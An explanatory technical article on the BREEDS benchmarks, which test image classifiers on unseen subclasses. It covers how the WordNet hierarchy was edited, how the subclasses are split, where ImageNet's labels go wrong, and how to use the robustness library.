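# Testing image classifiers on unseen subclasses: BREEDS and other benchmarks split along a class hierarchy

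## What the test asks and what it is made from

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list. Researchers usually test it on new photographs of the same kinds of thing it learned from. The benchmarks described here keep the list of names but test on kinds that did not appear in the training photographs. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives a simple example, in which a network learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and is then tested on whether it also labels photographs of Dalmatians "dog".

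Classifiers face this problem in practice because no training set covers every variety of each class. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, use the example of biodiversity monitoring. Biologists keep cataloguing new species, and a classifier with no label for a new species should still place it in the right genus or family. Santurkar and colleagues mention self-driving cars in unexpected weather and medical models used with an unfamiliar diagnostic setup.

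A *superclass* is the broad category the classifier has to name, such as "dog". A *subclass* is a finer kind inside it, such as "papillon". Some papers use the terms supertype and subtype, and others call a subclass a subpopulation or a breed. The benchmark's builders divide the subclasses of every superclass into two groups, seen and unseen. Images of the seen subclasses form the *source*, used for training, and images of the unseen subclasses form the *target*, used only for testing. In BREEDS, images in both sets are labeled only by superclass, so a bloodhound is labeled "dog".

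*Source accuracy* is the share of new images from seen subclasses that the network assigns to the correct superclass, which is what an ordinary test measures. *Target accuracy* is the same share for images from unseen subclasses. The *accuracy drop* is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points. Santurkar and colleagues also use *relative accuracy*, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy, to compare training methods that change source accuracy as well.

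One of the four BREEDS tasks, Living-17, has 17 animal superclasses with four subclasses each. For "dog", the source subclasses are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target subclasses are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The other superclasses include wolf, bear and fox, and the training images for "fox" include Arctic foxes, which are about as white as a Great Pyrenees. Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, on the source images. It classified 92.4% of new source images and 58.2% of target images correctly, a drop of 34.2 points and a relative accuracy of 0.63. Random guessing among 17 equally common superclasses would score about 6%, so much of what the network learned still applies to the unseen subclasses.

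Images of the unseen subclasses must not influence any decision made before the final test. Su and colleagues exclude them from training, from model selection and, with one declared exception, from any later adjustment of the model's confidence. A researcher who trains ten networks and keeps the one that is most accurate on the unseen subclasses has used those images for model selection.

### ImageNet and WordNet

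Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS from an existing dataset, ImageNet, whose labels are finer than the task requires. They grouped its classes into superclasses, so each original label now identifies an image's subclass. The method needs a dataset with many classes and information about how those classes group together, and ImageNet has both.

The grouping comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Its unit is the *synset*, a set of words that share one meaning. Synsets are connected by "is a kind of" links, so a papillon is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. ImageNet attaches photographs to these synsets. Its makers entered WordNet's synonyms into image search engines, and people checked the results (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122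 images in 21,841 synsets, about 650 for each. Researchers call this full collection ImageNet-22K.

Far more work uses ImageNet-1K, a subset of 1,000 classes that the organisers of a yearly competition picked out. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives its size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so most researchers report accuracy on the validation images. Each class has about 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training algorithms, gives matching counts per subclass for Living-17, with 44,200 images for fitting and tuning across 34 seen subclasses and 1,700 for testing across 34 unseen ones.

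With only fifty images per class, the target accuracy of 58.2% above has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.4 points, so a single run on Living-17 cannot distinguish two methods that differ by one point.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that ImageNet's training images came from several search engines and its validation images almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. BREEDS keeps ImageNet's split between training and validation images, so it measures both source and target accuracy on validation images. Any accuracy a network loses because of this difference should be about the same in both measurements, so most of it should cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

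The competition's organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. An unseen subclass taken from ImageNet-1K can therefore never be a finer kind of a seen one. The full collection has many more subclasses, but without this restriction. Su and colleagues use 25 broad categories, with 383 seen subclasses from ImageNet-1K and 3,872 unseen ones found only in ImageNet-22K. This design goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). Russakovsky and colleagues point out that classes in the smaller set may have children in the larger one. If a seen class is a breed and the larger collection also lists a variety of that breed, the variety is not a truly new subclass, so anyone who builds such a test has to check for these cases.

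### The setting in symbols

Write g for a subclass and P_g for the distribution of its images, that is, how likely one is to draw this or that photograph of, say, a papillon. Source and target are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

P_source = Σ a_g P_g

P_target = Σ b_g P_g

The sums run over all subclasses. The weights a_g and b_g are nonnegative, and each set sums to one. Yang and colleagues use this form for a family of shifts between training and test data. The test on unseen subclasses is the case where a_g = 0 whenever b_g > 0, so every subclass in the target has weight zero in the source.

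Each superclass must also have at least one subclass with positive weight in the source and at least one with positive weight in the target. Otherwise, the network might be tested on a superclass for which it had no training images. Su and colleagues include this condition in their definition of seen and unseen subtypes. The source and target use the same rule to assign subclasses to superclasses. In Living-17, 34 of the 68 subclasses have a source weight of about 1/34 and a target weight of zero, and the other 34 have the reverse.

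These formulas don't ensure that success is possible. The source images don't directly constrain how a network classifies a papillon. If the network labels one "dog", it must have learned to rely on something papillons share with bloodhounds and Pekinese, rather than on, say, the bloodhound's ears. The benchmark measures how often this happens.

### Neighbouring problems

The mixture form helps to keep the test apart from several others that researchers also file under robustness.

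Suppose the training images of dogs are 95% poodles and 5% Dalmatians, and the test images are half and half. The frequencies have changed, but every subclass in the test also occurs in training. A standard response is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training image by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability. The loss on each Dalmatian image is then multiplied by ten. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on representation learning, argues that such weighting often does little for large networks, but the weights are at least defined. If the training set has no Dalmatians, their weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no Dalmatian images to apply it to.

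Image corruption changes how the images in each subclass look without changing the subclasses' proportions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of damage, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. A photograph of a poodle still shows a poodle after fog is added. In BREEDS, the target photographs are as clean as the source photographs but show different subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues stayed within one dataset because a newly collected test set can differ from the old one in unintended ways, and the drop in accuracy would then combine the effects of those differences with the effect of the new subclasses.

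This test differs from zero-shot recognition, though the two sound similar. In zero-shot recognition, the network has to recognise a class for which it had no training images, usually with the help of a description that relates the new class to known ones. The correct answer for the photograph would be "Dalmatian", whereas here it is "dog", a label the network has learned from thousands of images. The network also gets no description here.

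In out-of-distribution detection, a program must flag inputs that fit none of its categories. A Living-17 classifier should flag a teapot, which has no correct label, but it would be wrong to reject a Dalmatian, which has one. Su and colleagues hesitate to call the change of subclass *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same. They hesitate because the term usually suggests a change in appearance, and here the kind of thing pictured changes. They seem right about how the term is used, but the change of subclass does fit the formal definition.

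### Two meanings of "subpopulation shift"

The BREEDS paper's full title includes the term *subpopulation shift*, which is used in two literatures. Santurkar and colleagues first define it broadly, as a difference between source and target in how well each subpopulation is represented. They then study the extreme case, where none of the target's subpopulations appear in the source, and note in a footnote that the same method could produce milder shifts with overlapping subclasses.

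Other authors define subpopulation shift so that it excludes the extreme form. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets from practical applications, uses the term only when every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change. If the training and test domains are disjoint, it uses the term *domain generalization*. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the test data as a new mixture of distributions that are already available. Zhai states the requirement most exactly, which is that any set of inputs with probability zero in training must also have probability zero in the test. The set of all papillon photographs breaks this rule in Living-17, since its probability is zero in the source and 1/34 in the target. Zhai sets such cases aside, arguing that the training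 sets of today's large models are so big that a test sample of a kind missing from them is very unlikely.

By these definitions BREEDS belongs under domain generalization, but its subclasses differ from typical domains. A typical domain in Koh and colleagues is a hospital, and every hospital supplies tissue slides both with and without tumours, whereas a subclass belongs to only one superclass. An algorithm that looks for features common to all hospitals can keep those that distinguish a tumour. If it looked for features common to all subclasses, including bloodhounds and garter snakes, it would discard those that separate dogs from snakes.

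The two literatures also tend to report different metrics. When all the subpopulations appear in training, researchers usually report accuracy on the one where the model does worst, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on a small subpopulation. BREEDS results are normally averages over the whole target set.

Yang and colleagues offer a more exact label. They treat an image as a set of core features that make the thing what it is, plus attributes that may vary, and they keep "subpopulation shift" as the name for four basic types of shift. Three of these concern misleading correlations, rare attributes and rare classes. The fourth, *attribute generalization*, covers attributes that have zero probability in training, given the label and the core features, but positive probability in the test. Living-17 falls under this type alone. For "dog", the attribute would be the breed, and the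 scheme assumes that a doglike core can be separated from it. The benchmark tests whether a network finds such a core in the pixels.

Papers use "subpopulation shift" in two senses. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes Living-17 and Entity-30 as much-used benchmarks for it, while *ODP-Bench* (2025) lists the most common datasets as Waterbirds (birds against land or water backgrounds), CelebA (faces of celebrities) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). The quickest way to tell which sense a paper means is to check the size of the smallest training group. Yang and colleagues count 56 images in that group for Waterbirds, 1,387 for CelebA and 506 for CheXpert. A method that does well on these three datasets has had at least some examples of every group to learn from, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do on Living-17, where some test subclasses, such as papillons,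 are absent from the training set.

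## Turning WordNet into a usable hierarchy of objects

WordNet arranges ImageNet's 1,000 classes under broader terms. Santurkar and colleagues decided against using the terms at a chosen depth as superclasses, because things with related meanings often look nothing alike.

Many of WordNet's categories are abstract. It groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings" because of their function, but training a network on roofs wouldn't teach it to give umbrellas the same label. The level of detail also varies widely. The part of the hierarchy under "dog" is 25 times as large as the part under "cat", so a node's distance from the top is a poor measure of how specific it is. A node can also have several parents. If a class belongs to two superclasses, both labels are correct, but a classifier that returns only one of them can be marked wrong.

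*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes an earlier attempt to divide the hierarchy into man-made and natural things. The top nodes are too broad to separate the two, since "entity" covers all 1,000 classes, "physical entity" 997 and "object" 958. Further down, "artifact" covers 522 classes and a node on the natural side covers 410. The researchers had to place the remaining 68 classes, including pizza, bagel, strawberry and volcano, by hand.

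### Automatic clustering

For a 2016 study of why ImageNet is useful for transfer learning, Huh, Agrawal and Efros ran clustering algorithms directly on WordNet to get superclasses automatically at several levels of coarseness. Santurkar and colleagues later used these clusters for comparison when they tested people on the hierarchy they had built, and looked closely at a bottom-up clustering into 36 superclasses.

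One of the 36 superclasses, "organism", contains all the animals, from stingrays to golden retrievers. Another, "produce", contains figs, lemons and zucchini. If a benchmark builder held out half the subclasses of each, the network might have to generalize from lemons to figs in one superclass and from retrievers to grasshoppers in the other. The average accuracy would then combine two very different tests.

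The clusters also inherit WordNet's abstract categories and its practice of giving a category more than one parent. "Covering" contains both window shades and pajamas. It shares 49 ImageNet classes with "commodity", including jerseys, diapers, bow ties and knee pads, so both labels are correct for a photograph of a jersey.

### Editing by hand

Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited WordNet manually, following two principles. First, nodes should be grouped by how the objects look rather than by more abstract relations such as shared function. Second, nodes of similar specificity should be the same distance from the root, however finely WordNet divides them. "Dog", for instance, ends up at the same level as "cat" and "flower".

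They used four operations:

- *Collapse node* deletes a node and connects each of its parents to each of its children. This removes a redundant layer and keeps everything below it in place.
- *Insert node above* gives a node a new dummy parent, which pushes it one level down.
- *Delete node* removes a node and all its edges. This is the operation for abstract nodes such as "covering".
- *Add edge* connects a node to a parent, usually because a deletion has left it without one.

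They also dropped some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. Every remaining node has a single parent, so the result is a tree.

The following illustrative example is much smaller than the real hierarchy and starts with ten nodes. The root, "object", has four children: "animal", "covering", "garment" and "fence". "Animal" has the children "cat" and "canine", and "canine" has the child "dog". "Covering" has the children "hat" and "roof", and "garment" also has the child "hat". The example has ten edges, one more than a tree of ten nodes can have, because "hat" has two parents.

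The builder wants "dog", "cat", "hat", "roof" and "fence" as superclasses at the same depth. Collapsing "canine" connects "dog" directly to "animal" and puts it at the same depth as "cat". Inserting a node "structure" above "fence" moves "fence" down a level. Deleting "covering" leaves "hat" with one parent, "garment", and "roof" with none, so the builder finally adds an edge from "structure" to "roof".

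| Node | Parent before | Depth before | Parent after | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | canine | 3 | animal | 2 |
| cat | animal | 2 | animal | 2 |
| hat | covering, garment | 2 | garment | 2 |
| roof | covering | 2 | structure | 2 |
| fence | object | 1 | structure | 2 |

The graph now has nine nodes and eight edges, the right number of edges for a tree of that size. If the builder had collapsed "covering" instead of deleting it, "hat" would have been connected to "object" and would still have had two parents.

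A short program can confirm that the result is a tree, but not that the grouping is sensible. The graph would still have passed the check if the last step had attached "roof" to "garment".

### The published files

The edited hierarchy comes with robustness, a Python library. The library's guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, describes three files. `dataset_class_info.json` gives the number, ID and name of each ImageNet class. `class_hierarchy.txt` has one edge per line, with the parent's ID followed by the child's. `node_names.txt` matches IDs to names.

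The library's `ClassHierarchy` object loads these files as a graph whose leaves are the original ImageNet classes. The function `get_nodes_at_level` lists the candidate superclasses at a chosen depth, and `leaves_reachable` lists the ImageNet classes under any one of them. The second list is a good place to start when checking a superclass, since a name like "footwear" doesn't show which classes it includes. The tree property holds if no ID appears more than once as a child in the edge file.

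A companion guide, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, covers the unedited hierarchy, whose edges are listed in `wordnet.is_a.txt`. Comparing the two edge files shows what the editors changed.

The first guide's sample code builds a target dataset from the unseen subclasses but mistakenly creates the target's image loader from the *source* dataset. Anyone who copies those lines will test on seen subclasses and find almost no accuracy drop.

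*Self-Supervised Classification Network*, a paper on classifying images without labels, reports 10 superclasses at level 2 of its hierarchy and 29, 128, 466 and 591 at levels 3 to 6. The paper calls this the default WordNet hierarchy, but it is probably the edited one, because its level-2 superclasses include "fungus" and "structure, place", whereas the nodes near the top of WordNet are as broad as "physical entity". The robustness guide also draws the subtree under "fungus" after choosing superclasses at level 2. If the paper did use the edited hierarchy, even that hierarchy puts "fungus" at the same level as "structure, place", which seems much broader.

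### Doubtful members

Another team following the same two principles could have built a different tree, and some memberships in the published one are hard to defend. These are the subclasses of three superclasses, as Santurkar and colleagues list them:

| Task and superclass | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-30, footwear | clog, Loafer, maillot, running shoe | sandal, knee pad, cowboy boot, Christmas stocking |
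| Entity-30, fruit | strawberry, pineapple, jackfruit, Granny Smith | buckeye, corn, ear, acorn |
| Non-living-26, timepiece | digital watch, stopwatch | parking meter, digital clock |

Acorns are fruit botanically and parking meters do measure time, but the first principle was supposed to exclude groupings based on meaning or function. An acorn doesn't look like it belongs with strawberries and pineapples. The knee pad isn't footwear by any ordinary standard.

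Whether the network's answer for such members counts as an error depends on the builder's choice, because an answer is correct only if it matches the superclass that the builder assigned to the image's subclass. Entity-30 puts "ear" (of corn) under "fruit", but it also has a "vegetable" superclass, with zucchini and cucumber among its seen subclasses. If the network labels a photograph of an ear of corn "vegetable", that is an error. The same answer would be correct if the builder moved "ear" to "vegetable", yet the network would be identical, because "ear" is an unseen subclass and moving it changes no training image.

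A doubtful member on the source side causes a different problem, because the network trains on it. WordNet has two entries named "maillot". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) quotes their definitions, which are tights for dancers or gymnasts and a woman's one-piece bathing suit. The tights are presumably the entry under footwear. However, *Confident Learning* (2019), which presents a method for finding mislabeled training images, estimates that 417 images in the first maillot class belong to the second. A network trained on Entity-30 may therefore learn that bathing suits are footwear. If it then labels swimming trunks, an unseen subclass of "garment", as footwear, it is applying what it learned from the training images.

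Doubtful members can't explain most of the drop in accuracy on unseen subclasses. In Santurkar and colleagues' experiments on Entity-30, which has 120 unseen subclasses, a ResNet-50 fell from 89.3% accuracy on the source to 51.2% on the target. Even if it misclassified every image of knee pads and of all four unseen fruits, removing those five subclasses would raise target accuracy only to 53.4% and shrink the drop from 38.1 to 35.9 points. That 2.2-point change is still larger than many differences between training methods. The effect can be much larger for a single superclass. Parking meters make up half of the target images for "timepiece", and none of the unseen subclasses of "fruit" is something most people would serve as fruit.

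### Overlapping classes

Some ImageNet classes are nearly the same thing under two names. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook", as examples of essentially duplicate pairs. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), for several pairs of classes, people consistently accept both labels for images from either class. The people who originally checked ImageNet's labels had little chance of telling some of these pairs apart because, for example, the Wikipedia links they saw for laptops and notebooks overlapped.

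If a builder puts one member of such a pair in the source and the other in the target, the "unseen" subclass isn't really unseen. This happens in BREEDS. In its Non-living-26 task, "laptop" is a seen subclass of "digital computer" and "notebook" is an unseen one. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, on ImageNet's training images, it labeled 44.6% of the laptops "notebook" and only 35.8% "laptop". Non-living-26 also has "breastplate" as a seen subclass of "body armor" and "cuirass" as an unseen one. In Entity-13, "corn" is a seen subclass of "produce" and "ear" is an unseen one.

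*Confident Learning* lists both of those pairs among the ten largest confusions in ImageNet's training set, with 476 breastplate images that look like cuirasses and 410 corn images that look like ears. These counts come from a model's predictions and should be treated with some caution. When people checked a random 500 of the images the method had flagged across ImageNet, they confirmed some kind of problem in 58%.

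Split pairs make the test too easy, while the parking meter makes it too hard. Non-living-26 has 52 unseen subclasses, and ResNet-50 gets 41.8% of target images right and 88.1% of source images. If it did as well on notebooks and cuirasses as it does on seen subclasses, its accuracy on the other 50 would be about 40.0%. If instead it got every parking meter wrong, its accuracy on the other 51 would be 42.6%. The two problems partly offset each other in the average, but only by chance, so a builder should check for both. A starting point for finding split pairs is Kisel and colleagues' list of 151 problematic classes in 48 groups.

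### Errors in the image labels

The labels on individual images can also be wrong. In the most thorough count, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images show objects from more than one class.

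The last figure depends heavily on how carefully the annotators look. Earlier re-annotations put it between 11% and 21.6%, but *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports about 40% for 625 classes that leave out most fine-grained wildlife. This suggests that the problem is worse for tasks made of objects, such as Non-living-26, than for Living-17.

Volkov and colleagues also estimated that error rates in six test sets derived from ImageNet were 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as on comparable ImageNet images. BREEDS wasn't one of the six, and these ratios probably don't apply to it, because those sets contain newly collected images. BREEDS reuses ImageNet's validation images and labels, including their errors.

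Many of those errors leave the superclass label correct. Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to check the validation images for "black-footed ferret", a seen subclass of "carnivore" in Entity-30. Only 2% showed the right species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets, which are also carnivores. All the validation images for "canoe", an unseen subclass of "boat" in Non-living-26, show kayaks. The benchmark therefore tests a different subclass from the one it lists, but "boat" is still the correct label.

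"Tiger cat", one of the two seen subclasses of "domestic cat" in Living-17, is more of a problem. OpenCLIP classifies 23.8% of its training images as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues consider this a fair estimate of the true share. A network trained on Living-17 therefore sees roughly 300 photographs of tigers labeled as domestic cats. Living-17 never tests the network on tigers, so the main harm is probably that it trains on fewer actual cats.

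Photographs with several objects are a more serious problem. Volkov and colleagues note that the original label usually depends on the search query that found the image, and often doesn't match the most prominent object. In Non-living-26, "barbershop" is a seen subclass of "mercantile establishment", and "barber chair" is an unseen subclass of "chair". Barber chairs tend to be in barbershops, so a network that answers "mercantile establishment" for a photograph labelled "barber chair" may be describing it correctly, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error.

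The new annotations make a fairer score possible. Volkov and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label of an image. The same rule works for superclasses. If L(x) is the set of revised labels for image x, the answer f(x) is correct when f(x) = s(g) for at least one g in L(x). The score leaves out images with no valid label. This would remove the penalty for the barbershop answer, but it wouldn't help with the acorn, where the label "acorn" is right but counting an acorn as a fruit is doubtful. It also wouldn't correct the labels of the training images, because the new annotations cover only the validation set.

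Label noise is still unlikely to cause much of the accuracy drop. ResNet-50's total error on Living-17's source images is only 7.6%, including errors due to wrong superclass labels. Wrong labels affect measured accuracy on both the source and the unseen subclasses, so most of their effect cancels out when the two accuracies are compared, unless they are far more common among the unseen subclasses.

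## Choosing classes, splitting them and checking the task with people

Once the hierarchy is a tree, a short program can cut a benchmark out of it. Santurkar and colleagues give theirs as pseudocode, which comes to six steps:

1. Choose a root. The task will cover only the part of the tree below it, so "entity" takes in everything, while "living thing" leaves out furniture and vehicles.
2. Choose a depth and collect every node at that depth below the root. These are the candidate superclasses. The program counts depth from "entity", at the top of the whole tree, even when the chosen root is further down.
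3. Choose a number of subclasses, N, and drop any candidate with fewer than N ImageNet classes under it.
4. For each remaining superclass, draw N of its ImageNet classes at random.
5. Put half of the drawn classes in the source and half in the target, also at random.
6. Replace each image's original label with the name of its superclass.

Translating the fifth step of the pseudocode literally into Python can cause an off-by-one error. The step sends subclass number i to the source if i ≤ N/2, which gives equal halves if the count starts at one. Python's `enumerate` starts at zero, so three subclasses would go to the source when N is 4. Step 4 also has to draw subclasses without replacement, because otherwise the same subclass could end up in both the source and the target.

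Santurkar and colleagues used this procedure to make four tasks. The table counts 50 validation images for each unseen subclass.

| Task | Root | Depth | Subclasses per superclass | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Target test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | entity | 3 | 20 | 130 | 130 | 6,500 |
| Entity-30 | entity | 4 | 8 | 120 | 120 | 6,000 |
| Living-17 | living thing | 5 | 4 | 34 | 34 | 1,700 |
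| Non-living-26 | non-living thing | 5 | 4 | 52 | 52 | 2,600 |

The number in each benchmark's name is the number of superclasses. Even Entity-13, which uses the most classes, includes only 260 of the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K.

### Living-17 from start to finish

Living-17 has "living thing" as its root and a depth of 5, where the nodes include "bear", "turtle" and "crab". Seventeen nodes at that depth have at least four ImageNet classes under them. ImageNet-1K has exactly four kinds of bear, so the program has to use them all, but it leaves out nearly all of the more than one hundred dog breeds.

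The random split then produced rows like these:

| Superclass | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| bear | sloth bear, American black bear | ice bear, brown bear |
| turtle | box turtle, leatherback turtle | loggerhead, mud turtle |
| wolf | coyote, red wolf | white wolf, timber wolf |
| monkey | marmoset, titi | spider monkey, howler monkey |

"Ice bear" is ImageNet's name for the polar bear. The network learns "bear" from two mostly black species and then has to apply the label to a white one and a brown one.

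Each superclass has only 100 target images, 50 from each unseen subclass. If a network got every polar bear wrong, its target accuracy for "bear" could be at most 50%, and its overall target accuracy would fall by 2.9 points.

ImageNet has 44,200 training images of the seen subclasses and about as many of the unseen ones. A standard run trains only on the seen subclasses. The training images of the unseen subclasses are used only in experiments that let a model learn from them, such as last-layer retraining, in which the researcher freezes all but the final layer of a trained network and refits that layer on these images.

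### What each choice trades

Superclasses are narrower at deeper levels of the hierarchy. In Entity-13, for example, snakes belong to "reptile", along with turtles, lizards and a triceratops. In Entity-30, one level down, they have their own superclass, "serpentes", and in Living-17 their superclass is "snake". A broader superclass can contain unseen subclasses that look very different from the seen ones, so Santurkar and colleagues suggest broad superclasses for a harder benchmark and groups of very similar classes for a milder one.

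The four BREEDS tasks don't follow that pattern. Entity-13 has the broadest superclasses, yet a ResNet-50 loses only 29.1 points on it (from 91.5% to 62.5%), less than on any of the other three. It loses 46.3 points on Non-living-26, whose superclasses are two levels deeper in the hierarchy. But the tasks differ in more than breadth. In Entity-13 the network trains on ten subclasses of each superclass and chooses among 13 superclasses, while in Non-living-26 it trains on only two subclasses of each and chooses among 26. The suggestion may well hold when the number of seen subclasses stays fixed, but these four results don't isolate the effect of breadth.

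Choosing superclasses deeper in the hierarchy leaves fewer subclasses in each. "Bear" has four ImageNet classes, so a task at that depth can't give every superclass eight subclasses unless it leaves out bears. Fewer subclasses also mean fewer test images and less precise results. For the same ResNet-50, the 95% confidence interval on target accuracy is ±1.2 points on Entity-13 and ±2.4 on Living-17. These intervals come from resampling and don't measure how the results would change if the program had drawn different subclasses.

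Taking an equal number of subclasses from each superclass keeps the labels balanced, so a network can't gain by favouring a common one, but it doesn't make the superclasses equally varied. The program draws from all the ImageNet classes under a node with equal probability, and ImageNet has far more dog classes than classes of anything else. In Entity-30, seven of the eight subclasses of "carnivore" are dogs. The source subclasses are Italian greyhound, black-footed ferret, Bedlington terrier and basenji, and the target subclasses are flat-coated retriever, otterhound, Shih-Tzu and Boston bull. A network could therefore get every target image right by recognising dogs, and the task would never test it on a bear or a lion. "Mammal" in Entity-13 is less extreme, with nine dogs among its 20 subclasses, but six of the nine are in the target.

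This follows from step 4 and not from the hierarchy, so it would be easy to change. A builder could first draw branches under a node and then one class from each. "Carnivore" would then probably include some cats, bears and weasels. But the task would no longer match the published one, so its results wouldn't be comparable with those in earlier papers.

Each task splits its subclasses at random, independently of the others, so a subclass can be seen in one task and unseen in another. The garter snake is in the target of Entity-13 but in the source of Entity-30 and Living-17. The parking meter is in the source of both Entity tasks but in the target of Non-living-26. A network trained on one task is therefore a poor starting point for another, because it may already have seen some of the subclasses that are meant to be unseen.

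The procedure can be used with datasets other than ImageNet. Santurkar and colleagues name CIFAR-100, Open Images and several other image collections whose classes are already grouped. They point out that where no grouping exists, the work of making one grows with the number of classes, not the number of images. They also suggest splits that need no hierarchy, such as dividing product reviews by brand or driving scenes by location.

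### Good, random and bad splits

Subclasses are assigned to the target at random, but a builder can also choose them deliberately. Santurkar and colleagues made two further versions each of Entity-13 and Entity-30, keeping the same superclasses. In a *good* split, seen and unseen subclasses share a parent in the hierarchy, so each unseen subclass has close relatives in the training set. In a *bad* split, which the paper describes as more adversarial, they are as far apart in the hierarchy as possible. The three options are named "good", "rand" and "bad" in the BREEDS library.

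The 20 reptiles in Entity-13, for example, are nine snakes, five lizards, five turtles and the triceratops. In the table below, the random split is the published one, and the other two are illustrations based on the definitions.

| Split | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| good | 5 snakes, 2 lizards, 2 turtles, triceratops | 4 snakes, 3 lizards, 3 turtles |
| random | 4 snakes, 3 lizards, 2 turtles, triceratops | 5 snakes, 2 lizards, 3 turtles |
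| bad | 9 snakes, triceratops | 5 lizards, 5 turtles |

Under the bad split, a network would have to label a turtle "reptile" after training on reptiles that were almost all snakes. Santurkar and colleagues found that target accuracy is lowest under bad splits, while source accuracy hardly changes.

The published random split is nearly as mild as the good one, as expected with this many subclasses. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 subclasses into two halves of ten. In 3,003 of them, all five turtles land in the target, and the same number put all the lizards there. A random split therefore has only about a 3% chance of leaving at least one of these groups entirely out of training.

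The odds are very different with four subclasses. The turtles in Living-17 fall into two natural pairs, the sea turtles (leatherback and loggerhead) and the others (box turtle and mud turtle). Two of the six possible splits keep each pair together, so a random split has a one in three chance of being bad. The actual split is good for the turtles, with one from each pair on either side. It is worse for the wolves, because the white wolf and the timber wolf are both grey wolves and both are in the target.

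Lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out over 17 superclasses but not within a single one, so it would be rash to conclude from the published Living-17 that wolves are harder for networks to classify than turtles. Even with the 68 subclasses fixed, the published split is one of 6^17, or about 17 trillion, possible splits.

A careful benchmark builder would repeat the experiment with several random splits. The easiest way to repeat it is to swap the source and target subclasses, which doesn't require a new split. Because the subclasses are divided at random, Santurkar and colleagues expect the two directions to be about equally difficult. If a training method helps in only one direction, the improvement probably depends on which subclasses were in the training set.

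"Good" and "bad" refer to distance in the hierarchy, which only approximates how different two subclasses look. A "bad" split may therefore be easy if the distant subclasses look alike.

### Making the split with the library

In the robustness library, an object called `BreedsDatasetGenerator` carries out steps 2 to 5. Its function `get_superclasses` takes five main arguments:

- `level` is the depth at which to collect superclasses.
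- `Nsubclasses` is the minimum number of subclasses a superclass must have. If the user leaves it as `None`, the library sets it to the size of the smallest superclass.
- `split` is `"rand"`, `"good"` or `"bad"`. With `None`, all the subclasses stay together and there is no target.
- `ancestor` is the ID of the root. With `None`, the task covers the whole tree.
- `balanced` fixes the same number of subclasses for every superclass if it is `True`.

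With the settings from the table of tasks, the call for Living-17 would be:

```
DG = BreedsDatasetGenerator(info_dir)
ret = DG.get_superclasses(level=5, Nsubclasses=4, split="rand",
                          ancestor="n00004258", balanced=True)
superclasses, subclass_split, label_map = ret
```

The ID `n00004258` stands for "living thing". `subclass_split` holds two lists, the seen subclasses of each superclass and the unseen ones, and `label_map` connects label numbers to names. The four published tasks also have ready-made functions, such as `make_living17`.

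Leaving `Nsubclasses` as `None` in a balanced task can waste a lot of data. If one superclass at the chosen depth has only two subclasses, every other superclass is limited to two as well. Setting a higher number by hand is usually better, even though it excludes the small superclass.

The library's guide describes a dataset with a "less adversarial" split, but the accompanying code passes `split="rand"`. Users who want this easier split have to pass `split="good"` instead.

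The more serious mistake in the guide, the target loader built from the source dataset, was still there in June 2026. The corrected line is:

```
loaders_target = dataset_target.make_loaders(num_workers, batch_size)
```

The faulty version runs without an error because both datasets use the same superclass labels. The guide then displays a row of images from each loader, and with the faulty line both rows show seen subclasses. Checking the second row for a papillon or Great Pyrenees is enough to catch the mistake.

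`make_loaders` returns one loader for training images and one for validation images. Target accuracy has to be measured with the validation loader. Before training, a user should also run `print_dataset_info`, which lists the subclasses on each side of the split, and compare the list with the paper's. Living-17 results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same split.

### Asking people to sort the photographs

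A large accuracy drop could result from a badly made task. If the unseen subclasses of a superclass have nothing visible in common with the seen ones, no classifier could connect them. Santurkar and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the task to people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

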